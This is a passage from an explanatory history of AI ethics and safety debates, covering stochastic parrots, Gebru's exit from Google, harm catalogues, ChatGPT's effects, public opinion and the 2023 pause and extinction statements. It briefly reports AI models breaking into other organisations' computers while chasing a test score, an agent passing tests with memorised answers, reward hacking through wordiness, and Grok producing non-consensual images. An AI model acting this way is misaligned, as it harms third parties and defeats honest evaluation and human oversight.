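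Their doubt rested on the theory that a language pairs forms, such as written words, with meanings. Training text contains only the forms, so they argued that a program that learns to predict text has no access to what the words are about. Its output seems coherent because readers habitually imagine a writer who wants to tell them something, and supply the meaning themselves. They concluded that a language model stitches together sequences of words it has observed "without any reference to meaning: a stochastic parrot". ("Stochastic" means governed by chance.) They also had experimental support, since BERT and similar models did worse on some tests of understanding once researchers removed accidental clues from the questions.

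The metaphor contains a prediction and a definition, and later evidence bears on them differently. The prediction was that language models would succeed only at tasks that a program can do by manipulating forms. By 2026, AI systems built on language models were writing large working programs and proving theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades, with computers checking every step. These proofs cannot have been pieced together from remembered text, because nobody had written them before. A defender could reply that mathematics is also symbol manipulation, but then "only form" covers almost everything people do in writing.

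Experiments on the insides of models support the same conclusion. In one, known as Othello-GPT, researchers trained a small network only on lists of moves from the board game Othello. The network developed an internal record of which pieces stood where, and when the researchers altered this record, the network's predicted moves changed to match. The network would not need such a record if it had learned only which moves tend to follow which.

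The definition is harder to refute. Philosophers still disagree about whether understanding requires an intention to communicate, or experience of the things that words refer to. If it does, no test score can establish that a model understands. The premise that models learn only from the form of text is out of date, because developers now also train them on images, and on coding tasks where the program runs and either passes its tests or fails.

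Some failures still fit the parrot metaphor. The *SpecBench* agent with a table of memorised answers passed tests without doing the task, much as BERT had. Leading models also continue to state falsehoods fluently.

This part of the paper warns that people can misplace their trust in software's output. In 2017 Facebook's software translated a Palestinian man's "good morning" as "attack them" in Hebrew, and Israeli police, treating the translation as his words, arrested him. People can make this mistake however much or little the software understands, and fluent text gives them fewer warnings of an error.

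### How Gebru left Google

Gebru and Google agree on much of what happened in November 2020 but disagree about what it meant. Platformer's *The withering email that got an ethical AI researcher fired at Google* reproduces both sides' messages to staff. Gebru wrote that the draft had gone to more than 30 researchers for comment and that she had told the policy and publicity staff about it before she began writing. Two months later, a vice-president called her to a meeting at a few hours' notice and told her to retract the paper by 27 November. Her manager could read her the objections from a confidential document, but she was not allowed to know who had made them.

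Dean told staff that the team had shared the paper only a day before the conference deadline, although Google required two weeks. Reviewers then found that it "ignored too much relevant research", including work on more efficient models and on reducing bias. MIT Technology Review's *We read the paper that forced Timnit Gebru out of Google* (2020) weakens this explanation. The draft had 128 references and mentioned several attempts to shrink models and measure their bias, but described them as insufficient. Nicolas Le Roux, another Google researcher, said that the company had always checked his papers for sensitive material and never for the quality of the literature review.

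Gebru told MIT Technology Review (2020) that she spent Thanksgiving writing a six-page reply and asked for a conversation. On the Monday, the vice-president replied by asking her to confirm that she had withdrawn the paper or removed the Google authors' names. Gebru then set conditions for staying. According to Dean, one was that she be told the identity of everyone consulted in the review. In Data Center Dynamics' account of her side, she wrote that she would otherwise resign after a suitable interval. She also emailed a group of colleagues, urging them to stop writing documents about diversity because "it doesn't make a difference".

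On 2 December Google accepted Gebru's resignation with immediate effect and cut off her email. Dean said Google was respecting her decision, while Gebru says Google fired her. She had offered to leave on a date to be agreed, but Google chose the date itself. Google also reportedly found her message to colleagues "inconsistent with the expectations of a Google manager", which is a reason to dismiss someone rather than to accept a resignation.

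### What the dispute did to trust in company research

By 15 December more than 2,600 Google employees and 4,300 other people had signed a protest that called the affair "unprecedented research censorship". The strongest evidence of censorship came from Google's handling of other papers. Dave and Dastin reported for Reuters that Google had introduced an extra review for "sensitive topics" that year, covering dozens of subjects from China to bias in its own services. In at least three cases reviewers had asked researchers not to show Google's technology in a bad light. A manager told one team to "take great care to strike a positive tone". The team's draft raised concerns that recommendation software can promote disinformation and unfair results, but the published paper said it can promote "accurate information, fairness, and diversity of content". The reporters could not establish whether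 Gebru's paper had gone through this review.

A second team had shown that language models can reproduce personal data and copyrighted text from their training. According to BusinessLIVE's *Google to alter how it reviews research, recording reveals* (2021), a co-author, Nicholas Carlini, told colleagues that company lawyers had changed "concerns" to "considerations" and "dangers" to "risks", and had cut the finding about copyright. Google replied that the lawyers had corrected misused legal terms. In a recorded staff meeting in February 2021, Dean said that Google wanted research on AI ethics but objected to figures "off by close to a factor of a hundred". He was right about the carbon estimate, but an error in one figure normally calls for a correction, and Gebru says nobody gave her the option of making one.

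NDTV reported that Dean apologised for how he had handled Gebru's departure. But on 19 February 2021 Google fired Mitchell too (Kahn, 2021, *Google fires another co-lead of its A.I. ethics research group*). The company said she had taken confidential documents and colleagues' private data, according to The Business Standard's *Google fires second AI ethics leader as dispute over research, diversity grows*. Mitchell said she had been trying to raise concerns about discrimination and Gebru's dismissal.

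Google's scientists had published more than 200 papers on responsible AI in the year before the dispute, so the company did not suppress the subject. But outsiders could no longer tell which findings had been removed from a paper before publication. Bender feared that other researchers would avoid risky topics, since many of the leading experts worked for large companies. Gebru wanted legal protection for people who do ethics research at companies and more money for independent work, but she did not conclude that companies should stop doing such research. In December 2021 she founded her own research institute, DAIR.

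### Two catalogues of harm

During 2021 other researchers tried to list the harms of language models systematically. In August more than a hundred people, most of them at Stanford University, published *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models*. They coined "foundation model" for a model trained on broad data that developers then adapt to many uses. Their main addition to Bender and colleagues' argument was that products built on the same model share its defects. Suppose three employers use unrelated screening programs, each of which wrongly rejects 10% of good applicants. The chance that all three reject a particular good applicant is 0.1% (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1). If the programs rely on one model and make the same mistakes, the chance is 10%.

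The Stanford report covers both traditions, but in different chapters. The chapter on society covers unfairness, misuse, environmental damage, law and economic effects, while badly specified goals and the control of advanced systems are in the technology chapter, in a section on AI safety and alignment.

In December 2021, Weidinger, Mellor and colleagues sorted 21 risks into six areas in *Ethical and social risks of harm from Language Models*. Most of the team worked at DeepMind, which belonged to Google's parent company. One team member, Atoosa Kasirzadeh, later helped compare the AI ethics and AI safety literatures. The origins in the last column below are approximate, since several risks have more than one.

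| Area | Risks | Example | Where the concern mainly came from |
|---|---|---|---|
| Discrimination, exclusion and toxicity | 4 | A model defines a family as a married man and woman with children. | AI ethics |
| Information hazards | 3 | Lee Luda, a Korean chatbot, gave out names, addresses and bank account numbers from its training data. | Privacy and security research; the term is Nick Bostrom's |
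| Misinformation harms | 3 | Doctors testing a medical chatbot built on GPT-3 asked if a fictitious patient should kill themselves, and it answered "I think you should". | Both fields |
| Malicious uses | 4 | A fraudster uses a model to write personalised scams in bulk. | Security research and OpenAI's fears about GPT-2 |
| Human-computer interaction harms | 3 | A chatbot seems human, so its user overestimates it and relies on it unsafely. | Studies of voice assistants, and both fields |
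| Automation, access and environmental harms | 4 | Automatic writing takes work from people in creative jobs. | AI ethics and economics |

Weidinger and colleagues mark each risk as "observed" or "anticipated". For example, they list all four kinds of discrimination as observed, and a model working out a military secret from scattered documents as anticipated. They also trace each risk area to a mechanism, which helps developers choose a remedy. A model leaks an address because the address was in its training data, so a developer can remove it before training. When a model guesses someone's religion from the way they write, deleting data does not help, so the developer has to restrict what the model may infer.

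Reducing one harm can cause another. Filters for toxic language wrongly flag African American English more often than other English, so a developer who relies on them may make a model politer but less useful to Black users. A model that refuses to discuss the Holocaust won't produce hate speech about it, but users can't learn from it what happened.

A less obvious argument is that a model that is right 99% of the time may be more dangerous than one that is right half the time, because people will come to depend on it. The better model makes one-fiftieth as many mistakes, so it would do more harm in total only if people acted on fifty times as many of its answers without checking them, or used it where mistakes matter much more. This could happen in medicine or law, where nobody would act on answers that are wrong half the time, but it is not true in general.

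The catalogue draws on AI safety research, citing DeepMind's work on alignment and treating false answers as a form of deception that could cause safety problems later. But it explicitly excludes superintelligence, the central fear in AI safety, and anything that depends on abilities several years away. It also leaves out most harms from training, including energy use, which Bender and colleagues discussed first, and it does not weigh benefits or rank the risks by likelihood or severity.

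The team finished the work in the summer of 2021, and its limits now matter. In July 2026, OpenAI's models attacked Hugging Face and other organisations, although nobody had told them to. The "malicious uses" area covers only people who intend harm, and no other area describes a model that breaks into computers on its own while pursuing a test score. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, written in 2016 about simpler machines, covered this kind of behaviour under reward hacking.

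The catalogue nevertheless became a standard reference. *Ethical Concern Identification in NLP* (2024) used it to sort the concerns that language researchers raise in their own papers, partly because most earlier works had discussed problems without classifying them. *The AI risk repository* (2024), a database compiled from many such lists, took a later version as its starting framework because it was among the most cited. A company laboratory thus supplied much of the vocabulary that outsiders now use to describe the harms of company products. There is little sign that DeepMind softened this paper in the way Carlini described. The paper cites Bender and colleagues throughout and reports that speech recognisers from five companies, including Google, worked less well for Black Americans than for white ones.

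## The release of ChatGPT and the widening of public concern

On 30 November 2022, a year after DeepMind's team catalogued the harms of language models, OpenAI released ChatGPT, a chatbot that anyone could sign up to use for free. OpenAI (2022) described it as a sibling of InstructGPT, a model it had trained to follow written instructions, and built it from a GPT-3.5 model that had finished training early that year. Two days before the release, OpenAI had announced another model from the same series (VentureBeat, 2022), but few people outside the industry noticed.

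ChatGPT differed mainly in being trained for conversation. OpenAI's trainers first wrote dialogues in which they played both the user and the assistant, and the model learned to imitate these dialogues. The trainers then ranked several replies to the same message, and OpenAI used the rankings for reinforcement learning, much as Christiano and colleagues had done to teach a simulated robot to do backflips. John Schulman, who co-wrote *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, is listed first in the acknowledgements of OpenAI's ChatGPT announcement.

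OpenAI illustrated the effect by asking both models about Christopher Columbus's arrival in the United States in 2015. InstructGPT wrote that Columbus was very excited to be there, while ChatGPT pointed out that he had died in 1506. Because the trainers preferred long answers that looked thorough, ChatGPT was often wordy, a mild case of reward hacking.

The release policy had changed more than the model. OpenAI had published GPT-2 in stages over nine months while a few university groups looked for harm. It released ChatGPT under a policy it called "iterative deployment", in which it releases a system, watches how people use it and corrects the next version. It asked users to report harmful answers and offered prizes of up to $500 in credits for good reports. OpenAI could alter or withdraw the chatbot at any time because it kept the model on its own servers, as it had with GPT-3. But under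 this policy, the public encounters new harms at the same time as the company.

### From a million users to a billion

ChatGPT had a million users within five days of its release, according to Bove (2023). Reuters' *ChatGPT sets record for fastest-growing user base* (2023) reported an estimate by the bank UBS that it had about 100 million monthly users by January 2023, which made it the fastest-growing consumer application in history. UBS based the estimate on web-traffic data showing about 13 million visitors a day. OpenAI's later figures are for weekly users.

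| Date | Users | What the figure counts |
|---|---|---|
| December 2022 | 1 million | Everyone in the first five days |
| January 2023 | 100 million | Monthly users (UBS estimate) |
| Mid-2025 | 700 million | Weekly users |
| February 2026 | 900 million | Weekly users |
| December 2026 | 1.2 billion | Weekly users |

In July 2026 OpenAI also announced that it had passed a billion active users, but AFP's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026) explains that this total covers all the company's products. The latest figure of 1.2 billion may be too high, because Radar Digital's *OpenAI questioned over number of ChatGPT users* points out that one person with several accounts or devices can count more than once, as OpenAI's own research acknowledges. Even if one in six were a duplicate, a billion people would remain.

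The 2021 catalogues already included most of the concerns that spread with ChatGPT. Their readers had to take the examples on trust, but now anyone could see a chatbot's mistakes firsthand by asking it for their own biography.

### Invented facts

OpenAI warned in its announcement that ChatGPT sometimes writes "plausible-sounding but incorrect or nonsensical answers". In 2023 Steven Schwartz, a New York lawyer, used it to research a passenger's injury claim against the airline Avianca. His firm's brief cited six court decisions that did not exist. Schwartz had asked ChatGPT whether one of them was real, and it had said yes. In June a judge fined Schwartz, a colleague and their firm $5,000.

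OpenAI gave three reasons why such errors are hard to remove. Reinforcement learning on human rankings had no source of truth to check answers against. Training a model to be more cautious also made it decline questions it could have answered. And imitating human answers can teach a model to bluff, because the best response depends on what the model knows, not on what the trainer knows. For example, a trainer who knows the capital of Burkina Faso writes "Ouagadougou", but a model that doesn't know this fact may learn only to answer such questions by confidently giving a name.

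Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025), most of them at OpenAI, added a further cause in *Why Language Models Hallucinate*. Most standard tests give one point for a right answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know", so a model can only gain by guessing. Suppose instead that a wrong answer costs *c* points. If the model's answer has a probability *p* of being right, then on average it earns

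*p* − (1 − *p*)*c*

which is above zero only if *p* is greater than *c*/(1 + *c*). With no penalty, even a guess with a 1% chance of success is worth making. With a penalty of three points, the model should answer only when it is more than 75% sure. The remedy is simple on paper, but it needs a model that can judge its own certainty, and a company that adopts it alone will see its model fall in rankings that still reward guessing.

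Lawyers continued to file text they had not checked, despite a warning on the product and wide publicity for Schwartz's case. Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher who collects court decisions about invented material in filings, had found several hundred by the end of 2025. These decisions do not show that models became less accurate, because far more lawyers were using them and judges had learned to look for invented material.

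### Authors' and artists' work

AI image generators alarmed artists before ChatGPT appeared. In August 2022 Jason Allen won a prize for digital art at the Colorado State Fair with a picture he had made with Midjourney. The judges had not realised that Midjourney was an AI image generator, but they stood by their choice. Other artists were angry on social media. They objected that companies had trained such systems on artists' pictures without asking, and that the results now competed with those artists for prizes and commissions.

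The first complaint concerns copyright, and a case against Anthropic shows how far American courts have addressed it. Three authors sued the company in 2024 for using their books to train its models. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup ruled that the training itself was "fair use", an exception in American law that allows some copying without permission. He also accepted Anthropic's practice of buying printed books, cutting them up and scanning them. But he did not excuse the company for downloading millions of other books from pirate sites and keeping them in a permanent library. Anthropic then agreed to pay $1.5 billion, or about $3,000 for each of nearly 500,000 books.

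The ruling gave companies a reason to buy books instead of downloading them. Anthropic had planned to scan between 500,000 and two million books in six months. In August 2026, journalists at 404 Media found that Amazon was also scanning and destroying books. Authors gain little from this, since a company needs only one copy of each book and may buy it second-hand.

The second complaint remains open. In the week of Alsup's ruling, Vince Chhabria, another judge in the same court, decided a similar case in favour of Meta, Facebook's parent company, but only because the authors suing it had argued their case badly. He thought that training would often be unlawful if the model could flood the market with competing works. Both men were trial judges, whose rulings do not bind other courts.

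### Cheating in education

New York City's public schools blocked ChatGPT on their networks in January 2023, then lifted the ban four months later. Such a ban had little effect on homework because pupils could use ChatGPT on their own phones.

To test how well a university could detect cheating, Scarfe and colleagues (2024) invented 33 psychology students at the University of Reading in England and submitted unedited answers by GPT-4, OpenAI's next model, to online examinations under their names. The markers, who did not know about the experiment, failed to notice 94% of the machine-written papers, and on average gave them marks about half a grade higher than real students' papers. The study covered one subject at one university, and the model did worst in the final-year module, which demanded more abstract reasoning, though models have improved greatly since then.

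Detection software is too inaccurate to solve the problem, just as OpenAI's detector for GPT-2 was too inaccurate to be used alone. In January 2023 the company published a new detector, which recognised 26% of machine-written text and wrongly flagged 9% of human text. If a machine wrote 20 of 100 essays, the detector would flag about 5 of them and about 7 of the 80 written by students, so most of the students it flagged would be innocent. OpenAI withdrew the detector in July because of its low accuracy.

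It is less clear how much cheating has increased. Before ChatGPT, Victor Lee and Denise Pope of Stanford University surveyed American high-school students, and 60–70% admitted to some form of cheating in the previous month. The share did not rise in 2023. Students may have changed how they cheated more than how often. But the 2023 answers date from the chatbot's first months. The Pew Research Center, an American polling organisation, found that the share of teenagers who had used ChatGPT for schoolwork rose from 13% in 2023 to 26% in 2024. Many used it to research a topic, which their schools might allow. Universities that want to be certain that students do their own work have gone back to supervised examinations and given up longer essays, which such examinations cannot replace.

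### Jobs

Chegg, which sold students worked solutions to their assignments, was one of the first companies to attribute a loss of business to ChatGPT. In May 2023 its chief executive told investors that the chatbot was reducing the number of new customers, and the shares lost almost half their value in a day. In October 2025 Chegg announced that it would cut 45% of its staff, and blamed AI and a fall in visitors from Google search.

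Chegg's trouble is weak evidence about employment in general, because customers who leave Chegg have more money to spend elsewhere. Erik Brynjolfsson, who had introduced the economic theme at the San Juan conference in 2015, and two colleagues at Stanford looked for a wider effect in the records of a large American payroll company. They reported in August 2025 that employment of people aged 22 to 25 in the occupations most exposed to AI, such as programming and customer service, had fallen by 13% relative to less exposed work. Employment of older workers in the same occupations showed no such decline. The researchers compared workers within the same firms, so general trouble at particular companies cannot explain the difference, but higher interest rates and earlier over-hiring in the technology industry might explain some of it. Economists at Yale University, who examined the whole American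 labour market that autumn, found no clear disruption since ChatGPT's release. Both findings can be true, because a loss among the youngest workers in a few occupations hardly changes a national average.

### Faked images

One of the most widely seen abuses of generative AI was sexual, whereas OpenAI had worried in 2019 that language models would produce political propaganda. In late January 2024 users of the social network X spread fake explicit pictures of the singer Taylor Swift, and one post reportedly had more than 47 million views before X removed it. Researchers traced the pictures to the message board 4chan. Members of a group on the messaging service Telegram had also been discussing how to get round the safeguards on commercial image generators. X briefly blocked searches for Swift's name, and Microsoft strengthened the safeguards on its image generator.

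Within days, four American senators introduced a bill that would let victims sue. Congress passed a different law first, the Take It Down Act, which President Trump signed in May 2025. It makes it a crime to publish intimate images of a person without their consent, whether the images are real or generated. Since May 2026, websites have also had to remove such images within 48 hours of a victim's request. Few victims have lawyers and millions of fans to report the posts, as Swift did.

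The law covers publication, so it does not stop a company from offering a tool that makes the pictures. In January 2026 users of X were asking Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's xAI, to undress women in photographs, and it often produced the images. Indonesia and Malaysia blocked Grok for a time, and British and European regulators opened investigations. Grok's developer also owned X, where the pictures spread, so it could have acted either when they were made or when they were posted.

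### Attachment to chatbots

Weidinger and colleagues had warned that people would trust a chatbot too much if it seemed human, but they said less about people becoming fond of one. In February 2024 Sewell Setzer, a 14-year-old in Florida, died by suicide after months of conversation with a fictional character on the service Character.AI. His mother sued the company, alleging that its product had made him dependent and harmed him. Character.AI stopped letting under-18s have open-ended conversations with its characters in November 2025. Two months later it agreed to settle the case, so no court decided whether the chatbot had contributed to his death.

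A single tragedy cannot show how common such attachment is. The polling company Gallup and the Digital Wellness Lab at Boston Children's Hospital questioned people aged 15 to 22 in 16 countries, and Gault (2026), in *Massive New Study Shows How Young People Feel About AI Companions*, reported the results. A third of them (33%) had used AI as a companion, 68% had asked it for advice and 82% had used it to look up information. (Gault gives the sample as more than 16,000; the exact number was 15,925, according to the Russian newspaper Век's *Исследование* (2026).)

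Few of these young people seem to have replaced their friends with AI. About 93% had at least one strong friendship with someone they met in person. In most countries, people with an AI companion were more likely to rate the relationship as middling than as either good or bad. Opinions varied widely between countries. Almost half of the Australians with a companion rated the relationship highly, compared with 12% in Poland. The United States, Britain and Canada, where much of the public argument about chatbots takes place, had the least enthusiastic users. Only 20% used AI every day, compared with almost 40% in Brazil.

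People who used AI as a friend also reported more loneliness. Gallup's researchers cautioned that this does not show which came first. Lonely people may turn to chatbots, using chatbots may keep people from others, or something else may cause both. The study suggests that lacking a trusted adult outside the family could be such a cause, since young people without one were especially likely to have no close friendships of any kind. Gallup's page for the report also names Pinterest in its title, and a social media company has an interest in how such a study portrays life online.

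The largest experiment so far only partly separated these explanations. Fang, Liu and colleagues (2025), at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and OpenAI, had 981 adults use ChatGPT for four weeks, randomly assigning them to text or voice and to personal or impersonal topics. Those who used it most each day ended up lonelier and more dependent on it. But participants chose how long to talk, so the experiment leaves the same doubt about heavy use as Gallup's survey does.

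Adults also form such ties. In a survey for *The Rise of AI Companions* (2026), a report by Elon University's Imagining the Digital Future Center, 27% of American adults who use the internet had significant emotional or social ties with AI. But when economists at OpenAI and Harvard University analysed 1.5 million ChatGPT conversations in 2025, they found that only 1.9% of messages were about relationships or personal reflection. The survey counts people, while the analysis counts messages, so someone who confides in a chatbot once a month and otherwise uses it for recipes counts fully in the survey but hardly at all in the analysis. The analysis also leaves out services such as Character.AI. Even so, ChatGPT users were sending about 18 billion messages a week, so 1.9% amounts to about 340 million.

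### Local officials before and after

For *Local US officials’ views on the impacts and governance of AI*, Hatz, Dreksler and colleagues (2025) happened to survey 524 elected officials of counties, towns and townships in April and May 2022, about six months before ChatGPT's release. They put the same questions to 504 officials in May and June 2023, about six months after it. They asked, among other things, whether respondents agreed that "AI should be regulated by the government".

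| Officials who agreed | 2022 | 2023 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 56% | 74% | +18 points |
| Democrats | 75% | 84% | +9 points |
| Republicans | 43% | 68% | +25 points |

Chance alone is an unlikely explanation for the overall change. For two random samples of sizes *n*₁ and *n*₂, with shares *p*₁ and *p*₂ in agreement, the margin of error of the difference is about

1.96 × √[ *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ ]

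which is 6 points here, so the true change was probably between 12 and 24 points. The difference between the parties is less certain. The gap between them halved, from 32 points to 16, but in Hatz and colleagues' full statistical model the extra movement among Republicans was not significant.

The survey cannot show that ChatGPT caused the change. Different people answered in each year, so nobody knows whether any individual official changed their mind, and a different kind of official may have replied in 2023. The party mix does not explain the result, because Republicans rose from 55% of the first sample to 59% of the second, which by itself would have lowered support by about a point. The larger obstacle is that image generators, OpenAI's more capable GPT-4 and a series of public warnings about AI all arrived between the two surveys or during the second. Even if Hatz and colleagues had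 questioned the same officials twice, they would have had no comparison group that had heard of the warnings but not of ChatGPT.

Officials did not expect significantly worse effects from AI in 2023 than they had in 2022. Across both years, 83% expected more surveillance, 69% more misinformation and 48% fewer local jobs, while 62% expected more innovation. Support for particular policies did not change significantly either, although each respondent saw only five of the fifteen policies, so the survey could easily have missed a change of less than about ten points. Plausibly, the officials had already believed AI would do harm and came to see it as a matter for government once it had arrived. However, 54% said they were not well enough informed to make decisions about AI.

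Meanwhile, legislators proposed many more laws on AI. Hatz and colleagues cite 88 AI-related bills in Congress in 2022 and 181 in 2023. State legislators introduced 191 in 2023, an increase of 440%, which implies about 35 the year before. These bills are a better measure of attention than of action, since the states enacted only 14 of the 191 and Congress passed no comprehensive law on AI. Most of the state laws dealt with a single use, such as deepfakes in political advertising or the profiling of consumers.

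### Headlines and public opinion

Most people learned about AI in those months partly from the news. In *‘What they're not telling you about ChatGPT’*, Roe and Perkins (2023) grouped 671 British news headlines about AI from January to May 2023 by theme, without setting the categories in advance. Warnings of impending danger formed the largest group, though many headlines explained the technology or told readers how to use it. The study included no headlines from before ChatGPT's release, so it can't show whether the tone of coverage changed afterward. The articles may also have been calmer than their headlines, which editors write to attract attention.

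The Pew Research Center's polls are more useful for tracking change over time. Pew has repeatedly asked American adults whether the growing use of AI in daily life makes them more excited than concerned, more concerned than excited, or both equally.

| Date of poll | More concerned | Equally both | More excited |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2021 | 37% | 45% | 18% |
| December 2022 | 38% | 46% | 15% |
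| August 2023 | 52% | 36% | 10% |
| June 2025 | 50% | 38% | 10% |

Pew ran the second poll about two weeks after ChatGPT's release, and opinion had hardly moved in a year. Concern then rose by 14 points in under eight months, over the same period that local officials came to favour regulation. This makes it less likely that the officials' shift was only a chance difference between two samples. The release alone did not change opinion immediately because people needed time to try the chatbot or to read what others were saying about it. The answers to Pew's question do not show which of these raised concern.

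Americans' concern about AI stayed level from 2023 to the middle of 2025, even as ChatGPT's audience multiplied. The survey question does not distinguish between kinds of concern, so someone who fears human extinction and someone who has lost illustration work to Midjourney give the same answer.

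## The pause letter, the extinction statement and later calls to slow AI development

Americans' concern about AI rose by 14 points between Pew's polls of December 2022 and August 2023. In that period, two organisations published warnings that newspapers reported around the world. In late March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, which had run the San Juan conference, called for a halt to training the most powerful models. On 30 May the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit in San Francisco, published a one-sentence warning about human extinction, which the heads of three leading AI companies signed.

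### What each text asked for

The Future of Life Institute published *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023) two weeks after OpenAI released GPT-4. The institute called on all AI laboratories to "immediately pause for at least 6 months" the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4. It wanted the pause to include every key developer and be verifiable by outsiders, and it wanted governments to impose one if the companies did not act quickly. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules. Work on less powerful systems and the use of existing models could continue.

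The letter combined the worries of both fields. Its questions were whether to let machines spread propaganda and take over all the jobs, whether to build minds that might replace people, and whether to risk losing control of civilisation. Its first footnote cites *Superintelligence*, *Stochastic Parrots* and DeepMind's catalogue of harms.

Verification matters because a company that pauses alone loses ground. In the Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI’s Open Letter* (2023), the institute guessed that the companies would like a pause themselves but felt pressure to carry on. Some made-up numbers show the difficulty. Suppose each of two companies values a joint pause at 3 and a joint race at 1, while a company that races alone gets 4 and its paused rival gets 0. Whatever the other company does, each gains 1 by racing, so both race and end up with 1 instead of 3. An agreement to pause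 would hold only if

probability of being caught × penalty > 1

If both companies expected a race to kill everyone, racing alone would no longer be worth 4, and each might stop if it knew the other had. They would still need a way to check.

Margaret Mitchell, the former Google researcher, objected that it was unclear what counted as "more powerful than GPT4", according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*. The institute answered that the amount of computation used in training is a good proxy for power. Researchers estimate it as

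operations ≈ 6 × parameters × tokens of training text

where a token is a word or part of a word. For GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters and 300 billion tokens, this gives about 3 × 10²³ operations. A limit in this form would be easy to state. But OpenAI had kept GPT-4's size and training computation secret, so nobody outside the company knew exactly where the letter's limit lay.

The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk*, a single signed sentence published on 30 May, says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside pandemics and nuclear war. David Krueger, who later wrote about the history of the label "AI safety", had suggested a single sentence because more people could agree to it than to a long letter.

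| | Open letter of January 2015 | Pause letter of March 2023 | Extinction statement of May 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request | More research on making AI robust and beneficial | At least six months without training anything more powerful than GPT-4 | Treat the risk of extinction as a global priority |
| Who should act | Nobody by name | AI laboratories, or governments if the laboratories refuse | Nobody by name |
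| Dangers | "Pitfalls" | Propaganda, job losses, replacement by machines, loss of control | Extinction |
| AI company leaders who signed | The founders of DeepMind | Elon Musk and the head of Stability AI | The heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic |
| Hinton, Bengio and LeCun | All three signed | Only Bengio signed | Hinton and Bengio signed |
| Signatures | More than 8,000 | More than 30,000 | More than 350 on the first day |

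Semafor's *The AI factions of Silicon Valley* (2023) reported that the leaders of OpenAI, Google and Microsoft, whose work the pause letter would have stopped, had not signed it. Sam Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed, and said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 at the time. Two months later he signed the extinction statement, which did not require him to change any plans. Bill Gates also declined to sign the letter but signed the statement.

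The signatures on the extinction statement of May 2023 are better evidence of what people believed than of what they would do about it. They are much clearer about belief than the signatures of 2015, which could be read as concern about lesser risks, such as unsafe self-driving cars. Eric Horvitz signed the 2023 statement, although the panel he co-chaired in 2009 had doubted a large-scale loss of control. Atoosa Kasirzadeh, who had helped to write DeepMind's catalogue of harms, also signed. But the statement gives no probability or date, so someone who feared a 1% chance of extinction in a century could sign it alongside someone who feared a 50% chance in ten years.

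The two organisations also differed in how they checked signatures. Pranksters added false names to the pause letter, including those of Yann LeCun and the Chinese president Xi Jinping, according to PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*. The institute said somebody had shared the letter before it was ready, and it then tightened its checks. Staff at the Center for AI Safety confirmed each signature on the extinction statement by email or personal contact, according to the center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*.

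### Why Hinton and Bengio changed their minds and LeCun did not

Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Yann LeCun shared the 2018 Turing Award, the highest prize in computing, for their work on neural networks. All three had signed a letter in 2015 that committed them to very little. By June 2023 they disagreed publicly about whether AI could cause human extinction.

Hinton, who worked for Google, did not sign the pause letter because he did not want to criticise companies while employed by one. He announced his resignation on 1 May. He told the *New York Times* that he no longer thought machines smarter than people were 30 to 50 years or more away. In *MIT Technology Review*, he said that a human brain has about 100 trillion connections and a large language model at most about a trillion, yet GPT-4 held hundreds of times more knowledge than any one person. He concluded that the way such networks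 learn might be better than the brain's. Digital models can also share what they learn. If 10,000 copies are each trained on different data, they can combine the changes to their connections, and every copy then has what all of them learned.

His point about copies is a fact about software. The comparison with the brain is weaker. A language model is trained on far more text than a person could read in many lifetimes, so its breadth of knowledge does not show that it learns more from each page.

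Bengio signed the pause letter at the end of March, according to *Yoshua Bengio joins hundreds of signatories in open letter*, published by Mila, the institute he founded in Montreal. He wrote in April that he would probably not have signed such a letter a year earlier, but that unexpectedly fast progress had changed his mind. He had thought human-level AI was decades or even centuries away and now considered 5 to 20 years likely. Later that year he wrote that he had known the arguments about loss of control for some time but had avoided thinking about them, partly because researchers want to feel that their work does good. Both men had accepted Bostrom's general worry about machines more capable than people without finding a new argument for it. ChatGPT and GPT-4 had changed their estimate of when such machines might arrive.

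LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, thought language models were the wrong route, so he did not make that change. He argued that they lacked a model of the physical world and could not really plan, and that human-level AI would need a different design that nobody had invented. In June 2023 he told the BBC that asking how to make such a system safe was like asking in 1930 how to make a jet engine safe. Andrew Ng had made nearly the same argument with his comparison to Mars, and the two held an online discussion that April to oppose the pause. LeCun also believed that an intelligent machine would not try to dominate unless somebody built it to, and that engineers would give machines safe objectives.

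Events since then have weakened LeCun's case. Systems built on language models now write large programs and prove famous theorems, which he did not expect of the method, though he can still point out that they are much less skilled with physical objects. The expectation that engineers would give AI systems safe objectives also looks optimistic after OpenAI's models broke into other organisations' computers in July 2026. Bengio's range of dates is still years from ending.

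Financial interests explain little of the disagreement. LeCun's employer, Meta, gave its models away and would have suffered from strict licensing, so it had an interest in his position. But he had argued the same way for years before ChatGPT, and Hinton had made no such arguments while Google paid him. People who wanted to defer to experts could find equally distinguished ones on either side.

### The objections of 2023

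Three days after the letter came out, Mitchell and her co-authors responded to the use of their paper in its first footnote with *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agree with some of the institute's proposals, such as marking machine-made media. Their main complaint is that talk of "powerful digital minds" takes responsibility away from the companies. They argue that people who think of a chatbot as an agent will blame it for what it does, when "accountability properly lies not with the artifacts but with their builders".

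Gebru and colleagues list three harms that they say the institute left out: companies exploit workers and take data without permission, synthetic media spread, and a few people gain more power. They want laws that make developers disclose their training data and answer for what their products generate. They also want artists, gig workers and the people who filter disturbing output to have a say in decisions that would otherwise be left to executives or to academics with Silicon Valley funding. They reject the idea that society can choose only how fast to develop AI, arguing that companies are competing for profit and that laws can change what is profitable.

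The letter's critics are partly unfair to it, since it did mention propaganda, job losses and legal liability for harm. But it treated most of these as future dangers and did not mention the workers and artists who had already lost out. The critics' dismissal of the models' abilities as hype now looks mistaken, but their argument about responsibility does not depend on it, because a company is just as responsible for a very capable system as for a poor one.

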